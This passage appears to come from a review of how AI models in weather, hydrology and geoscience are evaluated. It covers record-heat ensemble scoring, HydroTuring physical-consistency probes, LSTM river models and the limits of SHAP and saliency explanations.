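The choice of reference data can change which model scores best. Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts against the HRES analysis for their main results. When they used ERA5 instead, the ECMWF ensemble had a better Brier score for records than both AI ensembles at 72 hours, but not at 84 hours. The AI models had learned the finer temperature patterns of the HRES analysis, especially in mountains, and those patterns count as errors when scored against the smoother ERA5.

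Weather stations are a more independent check, and the AI models' lead over the ECMWF ensemble was much smaller there than on the grid. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved on the ECMWF ensemble's Brier score for record heat by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. But 50–52% of station records were hotter than any member of the AI ensembles had predicted, compared with 62–63% for the ECMWF ensemble. This is probably partly because a thermometer measures one spot while the forecast describes a whole grid cell.

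The original study has the same weakness, because Zhang and colleagues checked the standard AI models against ERA5 but checked HRES against its own analysis, which was slightly milder during the records they had selected from ERA5. They then repeated the comparison with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, checking every model against the HRES analysis, and HRES still had smaller errors on the records than the AI models. However, Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking.

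### Wind, storms and warmer climates

The case for AI ensembles is strongest for heat, which varies smoothly and provides large samples. It is weaker for wind and weakest for storm strength. Biegert and colleagues cite several studies in which AI models persistently underestimate cyclone intensity and peak winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates probabilistic models on tropical cyclones, but skill on storms like those in the training data would not show that a model can forecast stronger ones. Testing that would require repeating Sun and colleagues' experiment, which removed strong storms from the training data, with a probabilistic model.

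Rain forecasts are hard to judge because ERA5 represents rain poorly, so Zhang and colleagues left rain out. The record tests also cover only one year at a time (2018, 2020 or 2022). A few large heatwaves can dominate a single year, and Wessel and colleagues warn that individual events strongly affect their regional results.

These tests also cover a climate close to the one in the training data. They take place within a few years of the end of training, and each forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere, which most AI models still get from a physics-based system. Much of the unusual heat is therefore already in the inputs. A model that simulates the climate decades ahead gets no new observations along the way, and its errors can build up as conditions move further from the training record. Good five-day forecasts of record heat in 2022 are little evidence that such a model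 would simulate the heatwaves of 2070 correctly.

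## Can controlled tests show whether a model follows the physical mechanism?

A river model can lose 15% of its water and still predict the river's flow very well. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, fitted two simple models to the same daily flow record in a synthetic experiment. One conserved water, and the other sent 15% of the water it received to a sink that never appeared in its outputs. On the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), the usual accuracy score in hydrology, the first got 0.97 and the second 0.93. A widely cited guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good. The score is

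NSE = 1 − Σ(Qₜ − Q̂ₜ)² / Σ(Qₜ − Q̄)²

where Qₜ is the measured flow on day t, Q̂ₜ the predicted flow and Q̄ the average measured flow. It has the same form as the R² that mapping studies report.

Part of the reason for the high score is arithmetic. If a model gets the flow exactly right except that every value is a share b too low, then

NSE = 1 − b²(1 + m²/s²)

where m is the mean flow and s its standard deviation. If m and s are equal, a 15% shortfall still gives a score of 0.955.

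Fitting the model can completely hide a leak. In a hypothetical catchment, 1,000 mm of rain falls in a year, 600 mm evaporates and 400 mm reaches the river. A model that leaks 150 mm can still deliver 400 mm to the river if the fitting lowers its evaporation to 450 mm. Its river flow is then correct, but its evaporation is 25% too low, which would mislead anyone using the model to plan irrigation.

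The water budget exposes the leak. Over any period,

P + G − E − Q − A = ΔS_soil + ΔS_snow + ΔS_canopy + ΔS_groundwater + ΔS_channel

where P is precipitation, G any declared exchange with groundwater outside the catchment, E evaporation (including water that plants give off), Q runoff and A the water that people withdraw. Each ΔS is the change in one store. If the stores in the invented catchment end the year as they began, the right side is zero and the left side is 1,000 − 450 − 400 = 150 mm. That gap is 15% of the rain, and HydroTuring's limit is 5%.

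### How a probe works

HydroTuring is a set of 37 controlled tests, or probes: 24 on conservation of mass, seven on energy and six on momentum. Historical records contain too few conditions for such tests. Dividing six variables, such as rain, temperature and soil moisture, into ten classes each gives a million combinations. Forty years of daily records can include at most 1.5% of them. HydroTuring therefore generates weather from a random seed, which also stops developers from training on the test cases.

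The model runs in a sealed container, where it receives the weather and the properties of an invented catchment but not the pass limits. In 18 of the probes it runs at least twice, usually with one difference between the runs. One probe keeps the rain the same and makes the air 3 °C warmer, so more water should evaporate and less should reach the river. To pass, the model must predict a fall in runoff of at least a tenth of the rise in evaporative demand (the amount that would evaporate if water never ran out). It must predict the opposite effect for cooler air. Another probe adds a 120 mm storm on one day, and a model fails if it predicts less runoff on any later day than it does without the storm.

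The probes need testing too. Li and colleagues assembled 18 reference models that obey the relevant laws and 59 that each break one in a known way. They accept a probe only if it passes the correct models and fails the broken ones for the intended reason. For example, one broken model calculates its soil water as whatever amount balances the budget. This leaves no gap in the budget, but the soil ends up holding impossible amounts of water, so the model fails a separate check on storage.

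A single run can miss a fault. Another of the broken models caps runoff at 25 mm a day. The probe for extreme rain enlarges the largest storm up to tenfold and requires at least 10% of the added rain to run off. The capped model passed with four of ten random seeds. HydroTuring requires a pass on all three seeds it uses for this probe, and the capped model would pass with only 4 of the 120 possible sets of three seeds from those ten.

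### Results for 32 models

The team ran 32 models: three of the correct reference models, 22 process-based models and seven AI-based models. Of the 1,184 pairs of model and probe, 474 passed, 131 failed and 579 (49%) had no score, mostly because the model does not report the quantities the probe needs. For example, a test of the water budget cannot score a model that outputs only river flow. The process-based models passed 76% of their scored probes and the AI-based models 74%.

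These percentages are weak evidence that the two kinds of model are equally sound. Five of the seven AI-based models are versions of a single network, saved at different points in its training and built to conserve water. They passed 78 of 101 scored probes (77%), while the other two AI-based models passed 20 of 32 (63%). The models were also given different sets of probes. One that reports only flow is never tested on closing the water budget over the whole record, a check that every other model passed.

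The process-based models produced physically impossible results even though they are built on physical equations. HYPE put 363 mm of water into soil that could hold 320 mm, and SUMMA stored 20.3 mm on leaves with a capacity of 2 mm. The Xinanjiang model closed its water budget to within 2.5% over ten years, but failed to close it in 133 of 1,316 separate rain events. The most common failure was on the irrigation probe, which withdrew 380 mm of water over ten years. Of the 27 models scored, 22 failed to account for the withdrawal properly, and 20 of those did not respond at all. Many of them probably cannot represent a withdrawal, so these failures, a sixth of the total, may reflect missing processes more than faulty physics.

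### A flood-forecasting network

The most detailed case is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one time step to the next. It belongs to the family of models behind Google's flood forecasts, and the team ran it with its publicly released parameters. It outputs only flow, so just 11 probes apply to it.

It passed five of them. It did not react to a storm before the storm fell, it settled down under constant weather, and its total runoff stayed within the bounds set by rain and evaporation. A storm produced more runoff on wet ground than on dry ground, and enlarging the catchment tenfold left the depth of runoff unchanged. It failed the other six:

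| Change to the inputs | Requirement | LSTM's response |
|---|---|---|
| Same month of weather in hourly instead of daily steps | Runoff differs by at most 10% of precipitation | Differs by 73.8% |
| Largest storm enlarged up to tenfold | At least 10% of the added rain runs off | 7% runs off (35 of 526 mm) |
| No rain for two years | Runoff declines | Stays near 0.3 mm a day |
| Air 3 °C warmer | Runoff falls by at least 0.10 mm per mm of added evaporative demand | Falls by 0.088 mm |
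| Snow falls as rain | Runoff changes by at most 5% of the rain | Falls by 8.4% |
| 120 mm storm added on one day | Runoff never drops below the run without the storm | Drops 0.18 mm a day below it |

Some of these failures matter more than others. Anyone who uses the network only with daily data can ignore the first, which occurs because the network has no input for the length of a time step and treats an hourly rate as a daily total. The response to warming was in the right direction with all five random seeds but too small with three. It became stronger when the team updated the network's fixed description of the catchment's climate to match the warmer weather.

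The response to extreme rain is harder to justify. Soil that holds 320 mm cannot absorb 526 mm of added rain, and in the correct reference model between 56% and 100% of such rain reached the river. An LSTM's output has a built-in upper limit, which helped in the photosynthesis test by Reimers and colleagues but may have made the predictions worse here.

But the probes can't always show whether a network has learned the wrong physics or is responding to unfamiliar inputs. The catchment is invented, and the team had to derive some of the network's usual inputs from others and set some catchment properties to their training average. For another AI-based model, changing one reasonable guess of this kind reversed two verdicts. The results therefore apply to the released network together with the code that supplies its inputs, and Li and colleagues do not extend them to the full forecasting system.

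### Snowmelt without snow

A test on a real river gives clearer evidence that an LSTM can predict well without following the physical mechanism. In *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships*, Yokoo, Ishida and colleagues (2021) trained an LSTM to predict the flow of the Ishikari River in northern Japan from daily precipitation and temperature. Snow builds up there in winter and melts in spring. The network's NSE was 0.80 on three years of data held back from training.

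The researchers then gave the model ordinary temperatures and no precipitation. It still predicted a spring flood, with a peak of 558 m³ per second, about half the normal flow in the melt season. The river rises every year when the weather warms, so temperature alone predicted flow well in the training data.

With about 3 mm of precipitation a day through the winter, close to the real average, the model predicted a peak of 1,185 m³ per second, which is nearly right. But the predicted flow for the year increased by only 39% of the added water, whereas the real river carries about 87% of the precipitation. Raising the winter precipitation to about 4 mm a day lowered the predicted spring peak by 55 m³ per second.

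A year without precipitation is far outside the training data, but an average of 4 mm a day is within the range of the winters on record. Unfamiliar inputs therefore only partly explain the model's errors, although real snow does not fall at a constant daily rate. The experiment covers one river and 12 years of training data.

### Rivers in a warmer climate

More varied training data may help a model follow the physical mechanism. An LSTM trained on 15 Californian river basins predicted more runoff in some of them when temperatures rose and precipitation stayed the same. Three process-based models all predicted less, because warming increases evaporation. Training the LSTM to predict these models' evaporation and soil moisture as well as flow did not correct the error. Giving it their evaporation estimates as an input did, but only when the estimates came from one of the three models. A network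 trained on more than 500 American basins gave mostly realistic responses. It predicted more runoff in glacier-fed basins, where melting ice can increase runoff.

Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), who were among the developers of these networks, had argued in *Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods* that a network trained on hundreds of basins learns many kinds of behaviour and could adapt to a changing climate. They called their analysis a proof of concept. The idea resembles the proposed translocation in weather models, since it uses today's warm basins to represent cool basins in a warmer future. However, warm basins also differ from cool ones in their soils and vegetation, which a cool basin will not acquire simply because the air warms.

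Getting the direction right is also a fairly easy test. *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* (Wi and Steinschneider, 2024) applies a stricter one to three deep-learning and three process-based models. Evaporative demand is commonly estimated from either temperature or the energy available at the surface, and the temperature-based method exaggerates the effect of warming. A sound model should therefore lose less water under warming when it receives the energy-based estimate. A deep-learning model may not, because temperature and evaporative demand rise and fall together in historical records, so it can fit those records by relying on either.

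### Floods larger than any in training

The HydroTuring paper cites *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that deep-learning models degrade more than well-calibrated process-based models on events beyond their training record, but the cited paper reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

Frame and colleagues compared four models on 498 American catchments. They trained an ordinary LSTM and one whose design forces it to conserve water. They also calibrated the Sacramento model, a simplified process-based model, and used existing output from the US National Water Model, a more detailed one. For the extreme test, training included only years whose highest flow was one that a river reaches at least once in five years on average. The test years all had larger floods. An ordinary test split the data by date instead. The medians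 across catchments were:

| Model | NSE, ordinary test | NSE, large-flood years | Bias in highest 2% of flows, ordinary test | Same bias, large-flood years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −7% | −17% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | −13% | −24% |
| Sacramento model | 0.63 | 0.66 | −16% | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −13% | −20% |

Flow varies more in large-flood years, which raises NSE, so the higher scores in those years do not mean that floods are easier to predict. The useful comparison is between models in the same column. The LSTM had the best NSE and the smallest underestimate of high flows.

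Its underestimate more than doubled, from 7% to 17%. That ten-percentage-point increase was larger than the National Water Model's seven, which gives HydroTuring's interpretation some support. But the National Water Model had a slight advantage, because its developers had calibrated it on different years and nobody could recalibrate it for this test. The test is also limited evidence about extrapolation. A one-in-six-year flood is not very extreme, and the LSTMs learned from all the catchments together, so a flood without precedent in one river may have resembled floods in others.

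The Sacramento model, coupled with the same snow model, is also one of HydroTuring's three correct references. It passed all 25 probes on which it was scored, but in this comparison it was less accurate than the LSTM on floods outside both models' training data. The two papers used different LSTMs and Sacramento set-ups, so their results are not directly comparable, but a model can evidently obey conservation laws without predicting floods especially well.

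### What a physical constraint buys

Forcing the LSTM to conserve water lowered its NSE in large-flood years from 0.81 to 0.77. A true physical law can make predictions worse here because it applies to the water that actually fell, while the model receives only the water that gauges recorded. Suppose 1,000 mm of rain and snow falls on a mountain basin, but wind carries much of the snow past the gauges, so they record 700 mm, and the river carries 750 mm. A model that conserves the recorded water cannot produce the observed flow, but an unconstrained network can learn to compensate for what the gauges missed.

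Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *On Strictly Enforced Mass Conservation Constraints for Modeling the Rainfall-Runoff Process*, found that deep-learning models learn to correct for data errors that vary in space and time, but that this explained only a small part of their advantage over simpler hydrological models. Such corrections also make HydroTuring's results harder to interpret, because a network that has learned one could fail a mass probe, where the rainfall is exact, even though the correction makes it more accurate on the real river.

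A model can conserve water and still get other responses wrong. All five saved versions of HydroTuring's water-conserving network closed the water budget to within 0.001% of precipitation, but each failed between two and six other probes. In the worst version, doubling a storm increased runoff by 1.17 times the added rain, and a storm on wet ground produced 2.3 mm less runoff than the same storm on dry ground. A model can make both errors while conserving water if it moves water into and out of storage incorrectly.

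Building in more physics did not solve the problem either. Another AI-based model, dHBV, has explicit stores for snow and soil water, and a neural network sets its parameters. It failed six of 21 probes. When snow was replaced with rain, its predicted runoff changed by an amount equal to 34.8% of the rain.

### Accurate orbits and a false law of gravity

Simulated planets make a clearer test than rivers because the law that generated the data is known exactly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet had not moved.

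Kepler could predict orbits before Newton explained them with a force. To find out whether the network had got beyond Kepler, Vafa and colleagues examined how it learns new tasks from little data. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine their future motion. These quantities make up the system's state. The team's "inductive bias probe" tests whether the network relies on the state when the data leave several answers open:

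1. Create 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples whose outputs are a simple function of the state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it a little further.
3. Give every copy the same new inputs and check whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions.

The team compared the network with a model that receives the true state directly, and the network did poorly by comparison. It often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

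The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They first supplied 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system's planets, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 9,000 two-body systems, together with two known values from each of 1,000 test systems. They summarised its predictions with symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers.

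The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of 1,000 predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. The search was capable of finding the right formula, because it recovered Newton's law all five times when the predictions came from a simple method that looked up the two known cases with the most similar true state.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That goes further than the evidence, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. If no short formula fits the network's predictions, the search may return a different, poorly fitting formula each time. The safer conclusion is that the predictions did not follow Newton's law.

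A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the orbits alone may not have taught the network how strong the force on each planet was. The solar-system test addressed this by scaling the forces so that this mass dropped out, and the larger test by giving the network two known forces from every test system. Another experiment, on pairs of bodies with similar masses, also produced a wrong formula.

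A network can do badly on this probe and still have learned something that transfers. The team trained other transformers on records of the board game Othello. These networks' top prediction was almost always a legal move, but they tended to treat different positions alike when those positions allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned such a network to predict which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network of the same design without the earlier training.

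### Drawing conclusions from failures and passes

A failed probe shows that a model, set up in a particular way, responds wrongly to a particular change, provided that the expected response is right. For example, it is reasonable to expect warming to reduce runoff in most basins, but not below a melting glacier. The failure also matters only if users will encounter something like the tested change. A dam operator needs the model to respond correctly to an extreme storm, but may never use hourly data.

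To find out whether unfamiliar inputs caused a failure, a tester can reduce the change in the inputs until they fall within the range of the training data. If the wrong response persists, as it did in the Ishikari's wetter winters, the model has probably learned the wrong relation. Testing on real catchments would also help distinguish these two causes, and a planned extension of HydroTuring would combine its generated weather with catchments that have flow gauges.

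How much a pass is worth depends on how often a faulty model would also pass. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model is sound or that it has the 25 mm cap described above. A sound model always passes the extreme-rain probe, and the capped one passes with 40% of seeds. The chance that the model is sound is then

after passing with one seed: 1 / (1 + 0.40) = 71%

after passing with three seeds: 1 / (1 + 4/120) = 97%

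This is strong evidence against that cap, but it is no evidence against a fault that the probe cannot trigger. One of HydroTuring's broken models leaks only outside the range of conditions it was built for, so no test within that range would catch it. For any finite set of probes, as for ordinary test data, there is always another function that gives the same answers on that set and different answers elsewhere. Passing can therefore rule out particular wrong mechanisms, but it cannot prove that the model has the right one.

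A pass is even weaker evidence if the developer used the same probes to choose the model. Li and colleagues suggest using probe results to help choose among saved versions of a network. This could improve the model, since one version of the water-conserving network failed two probes and a later version failed six. But the chosen version's results on those probes would no longer be independent evidence, for the same reason that the best test score from thousands of settings is inflated. HydroTuring lets an evaluator add private probes, which can test the chosen version on cases that were not used to select it.

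## Do explanation methods reveal what a prediction rests on?

HydroTuring's probes show how a model responds to changes that a tester chose in advance. Explanation methods start from a prediction and estimate how much each input contributed to it. Environmental scientists often use feature attribution, which gives each input a score, and calculate the scores with SHAP, which approximates the Shapley value from game theory.

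### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

An invented flood model predicts a flow of 10 m³ per second on a dry reference day and 50 today, when rain is falling on wet soil. Changing only the rain to today's value gives 30, and changing only the soil gives 14. Rain therefore adds 20 if it comes first and 36 if it comes after the soil, while the soil adds 4 or 20. The Shapley value averages over the two orders:

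rain: (20 + 36)/2 = 28

soil: (4 + 20)/2 = 12

The scores add up to 40, the difference between the two predictions. For n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have today's values and all others have their reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs, an exact calculation can take over a million runs of the model, so the software usually works from a sample.

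Shapley values do not show how the inputs work together. Rain and wet soil together add 16 m³ per second beyond their separate effects, and the Shapley value gives half of that to each input. A model in which rain always adds 28 and wet soil always adds 12 would get the same scores for today's prediction. *InstaSHAP* (2025) identifies interaction and correlation between inputs as the two things that Shapley values alone cannot capture.

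The scores also depend on the reference they are measured against. In *Carefully Choose the Baseline* (2023), Mamalakis and colleagues explained a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results. The credit was spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics when the reference was 0 °C, but went mainly to land and the mid-latitude oceans when it was the 1850–1880 average, because the scores then showed which regions made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period. Both maps are valid, but readers need to know which question each one answers.

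### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose inputs a and b are equal in every training case, and the outcome is always four times their shared value. One training run might produce the model 4a, another 4b and another 2a + 2b. All are perfect on the training data and on any held-back sample of it. With zero as the reference, they compare as follows:

| Model | Prediction where a = 3, b = 3 | Credit to a | Credit to b | Prediction where a = 2, b = 0 |
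|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4a | 12 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| 4b | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 2a + 2b | 12 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Every score in the table is correct for its model, but none shows whether a or b produces the outcome in the world, because the data do not contain that information. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) likewise says that if a model uses only one of two correlated inputs, it is legitimate to give that input all the credit.

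Environmental data contain many such pairs. Temperature falls with elevation, so a biomass model for a mountain range can rely on either. If the climate warms by 3 °C, a model that relies only on elevation will predict no change, because elevations stay the same. An attribution that assigns all the importance to elevation helps identify this weakness in the model, but it does not show that temperature is unimportant to trees.

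Calculating the scores for 4a requires running the model on a = 3 with b = 0, which never occurs in the data. A flexible model could output almost anything for such a combination. A variant called conditional SHAP avoids this by filling in unknown inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. But a can then be inferred from b, so b gets half the credit in model 4a even though the model doesn't use it. If a and b average zero, all three models get scores of 6 and 6, so the scores don't show that the models give different outputs when a and b differ.

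Some researchers discard correlated inputs before fitting a model. Higgs and colleagues cite a study of monsoon storms in which Hunt and Turner removed inputs until no pair had a correlation of 0.5 or more. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but the score of a remaining input may include the effect of one that was removed.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) generalise the example in *The Attribution Impossibility*. If retraining can produce models that rank two inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, so the survey needs confirmation, but the core proof is only four lines long. They propose averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models, so that interchangeable inputs tie. Those averages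 describe the whole collection of models and could mislead someone who deploys only one of them.

### Shortcuts that explanations helped to find

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported that AI systems could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation methods to show that such systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The systems appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals.

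Explanations alone could not have established this. Researchers had to know what the disease looks like on an X-ray to recognise that the systems were using something else, and they needed X-rays from other hospitals to show that accuracy fell. DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on outside images is not enough either. For example, two hospitals might both use portable machines for their sickest patients, and a model that recognised those machines would do well at both.

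Another option is to test the data for shortcuts before training a model on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes detectors that each respond to one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detector can separate the COVID-19 images from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

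*Aggregating XAI methods for insights into geoscience models*, by Krell, Kamangir and Collins, examines FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog. The paper found that FogNet used inputs related to how fog develops, which helped explain its good overall performance. But FogNet also relied on patterns typical of the most common type of fog when predicting every other type. Here too, the researchers needed meteorological knowledge to interpret the scores. Measuring the forecast error separately for each type of fog would show how much this reliance worsens the forecasts.

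### Maps that look convincing

For pictures, the scores usually form a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance. A map that highlights the animal in a camera-trap picture can reassure people that the model relied on the animal. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so maps that depend on that learning should change.

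Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Plain gradients measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, and GradCAM uses gradients in a late layer of the network. Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference picture. Its maps still looked similar, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared.

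These checks can rule out a method, but passing them does not show that it is accurate. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites a finding by Yona and Greenfeld that the results depend on the data used, so the checks should not be the only basis for comparing methods.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested in *Feature salience* whether saliency maps can reveal a shortcut. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs. For some networks, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. For others, the watermark appeared on half the pictures of each animal, or on none. The first group learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, was 0.92 when the watermark was still more common on dogs and 0.79 when it was equally common on both animals.

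All five explanation methods highlighted the watermark in every group, including the networks trained without watermarks. A watermark's presence in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area. Whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training explained at most 3%. Seeing the watermark highlighted would therefore have told a user very little about whether the network relied on it as a shortcut, whereas the drop from 0.92 to 0.79 showed the problem directly.

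Some of the highlighting may have been accurate. Networks trained on pictures without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures had a watermark, so the watermark did affect their output. The sign of the maps' scores might have shown whether the watermark counted towards "dog", but Clark and colleagues ignored it. Still, the maps did not distinguish a learned association from a harmless response to a conspicuous shape, which a user looking for shortcuts needs to do.

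A shortcut that nobody suspects is even harder to find, especially if it is not confined to one part of the image. In the invented forest survey, the low autumn light affects the whole photograph. A saliency map might highlight the tree crowns whether the model uses their shape or their brightness, and a user who had not thought about the season would probably approve of the map.

### Geoscience tests with a known answer

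Researchers can measure an explanation's accuracy only if they know the correct scores. In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) generated artificial sea surface temperature maps of 460 ocean cells, with correlations based on real data. They defined the outcome as the sum of 460 functions, one for each cell, so a cell's true contribution is the value of its function. They strengthened the correlations in steps and trained 360 networks, using between 1,000 and a million maps for each.

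With a million maps, the networks closely recovered the true functions, and the SHAP scores were nearly perfect at every level of correlation. With 1,000 maps, stronger correlation did not lower the scores' average agreement with the truth, but it made the agreement vary much more from one explanation to the next. The team also checked whether high-scoring cells affected the networks' output, and stronger correlation did not make the results worse. They conclude that the methods described the networks about as well as they did under weaker correlation, but that the networks had learned different functions with similar accuracy. This is the problem of 4a and 4b in a more realistic setting.

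The more closely the scores from different networks agreed, the closer they were to the truth. A developer who does not know the right answer can therefore retrain a network several times and distrust the scores if they vary widely. Krell and colleagues say this still needs testing on other data and network types. Scoring blocks of neighbouring cells also made the results much more consistent. But for FogNet, different ways of grouping the inputs could lead to opposite descriptions of the model.

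Higgs and colleagues trained a network to imitate the Lorenz system and compared its responses with the known physics. The system consists of three equations, published in 1963, that describe a simplified, chaotic form of convection. They determine exactly how a forecast should respond to a small change in each starting value. The network's forecasts were almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9999, but its responses to such changes matched the physics least in the stable parts of the system, where it forecast best. Small errors hardly grow there, so a network can respond wrongly to its inputs and still predict well.

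A gradient is the exact derivative of the network, so a mismatch between the gradients and the physics is a fault in what the network learned. A model can therefore forecast accurately, and an explanation can describe it correctly, even when the model's responses to its inputs are physically wrong. The Lorenz paper has not yet passed peer review, and the system it studies has only three variables.

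Physics-based models provide only an approximate standard, because nobody has exact equations for how the real atmosphere responds. Higgs and colleagues describe two comparisons between these models and AI weather models. For the storm Xynthia, the sensitivities of an AI model and a physics-based model both highlighted the same narrow band of moist air. In the other, GraphCast's sensitivities lacked the expected pattern upwind, and its sensitivity to moisture was about ten times too high.

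*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports more favourable results for SHAP. It tests how well explanations can predict, using 13 real datasets and nine artificial designs. SHAP's explanations contained the most predictive information, and those from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case, contained the least. Krell and colleagues also tried LIME and found practically no agreement with the true scores. But predictive information is not evidence that a model has the right mechanism, because explanations of 4a and 4b would both predict perfectly wherever a and b are equal.

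Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an explanation can serve as a test of a model only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For example, an explanation that attributes predicted biomass entirely to elevation can meet this standard because it implies that raising the temperature input by 3 °C should barely change the prediction, which a tester can check by rerunning the model.

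### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that people should not rely on complex models with explanations added afterwards for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that was right about the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She recommends models that people can read directly. One kind is the generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input:

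score = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Plotting the curves shows what each input contributes. Horinouchi and colleagues developed an even simpler model to predict whether tropical cyclones will intensify rapidly. It counts how many of 12 measurements fall within favourable ranges.

A pneumonia study from the mid-1990s shows why being able to read a model can matter. The researchers wanted to predict which patients had a low risk of dying and could recover at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a rule-based model fitted to the same kind of data had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Caruana (2017) explains that this pattern was real because patients with asthma tended to seek help sooner, and doctors considered them to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. The team decided the neural networks were not safe to use and chose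 logistic regression instead.

Suppose intensive care lowers the risk for patients with asthma from 20% to 5%, and other patients have a risk of 10%. A model that predicts 5% for asthma patients is right and would pass a test on held-back patients who received the same care. If a hospital used that prediction to send asthma patients home, their risk would be 20%. To recognise the danger, the team needed to know both the rule and how doctors treated these patients.

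A modern GAM later showed that chest pain and heart disease also seemed to lower the risk, two patterns absent from the rules. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, says the team believes the original neural network had learned these patterns too.

Evidence is mixed on how much less accurate readable models are. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) write in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that logistic regression and single decision trees are often significantly less accurate than neural networks or boosted trees. According to the AAAS summary, newer GAMs appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems, though this is the view of a researcher who promotes them. In Frey's study of fisheries and irrigation systems, linear regression did far worse than neural networks. A GAM might have narrowed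 that gap, because it can fit curves as well as straight lines.

GAMs are better suited to inputs that mean something on their own, such as age or rainfall, than to pixels or cells of a weather map, which mean little without their neighbours. The artificial outcome that Krell and colleagues used was a sum of 460 curves. A GAM could therefore have represented it exactly, but few people could make sense of the resulting 460 plots.

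A readable model can also rely on a shortcut. The pneumonia GAM learned that asthma lowers the risk, just as the rule-based model had. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. Readability also doesn't help to choose between correlated inputs, since 4a and 4b are both as easy to read as a model can be.

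Deleting the asthma input may not repair the model. If the data also record asthma drugs, a refitted model could use those instead, just as 4b can replace 4a. With a GAM, the developer can keep the input and edit its curve. But if nearly all the asthma patients in the data received intensive treatment, the data cannot show what their risk would be without it. The developer would have to base the new value on medical judgement or on records of patients whom doctors treated differently.

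## What can be learned by examining a model's internal workings?

People can understand a generalised additive model by looking at its curves, but they cannot understand GraphCast, which has 36.7 million parameters, this way. Researchers can instead record a network's activity (the numbers it computes between input and output) and look for meaningful patterns in it. They call this mechanistic interpretability and developed it largely on language models. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026), researchers have not yet applied it extensively to AI weather models.

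### Looking for snow in a river model

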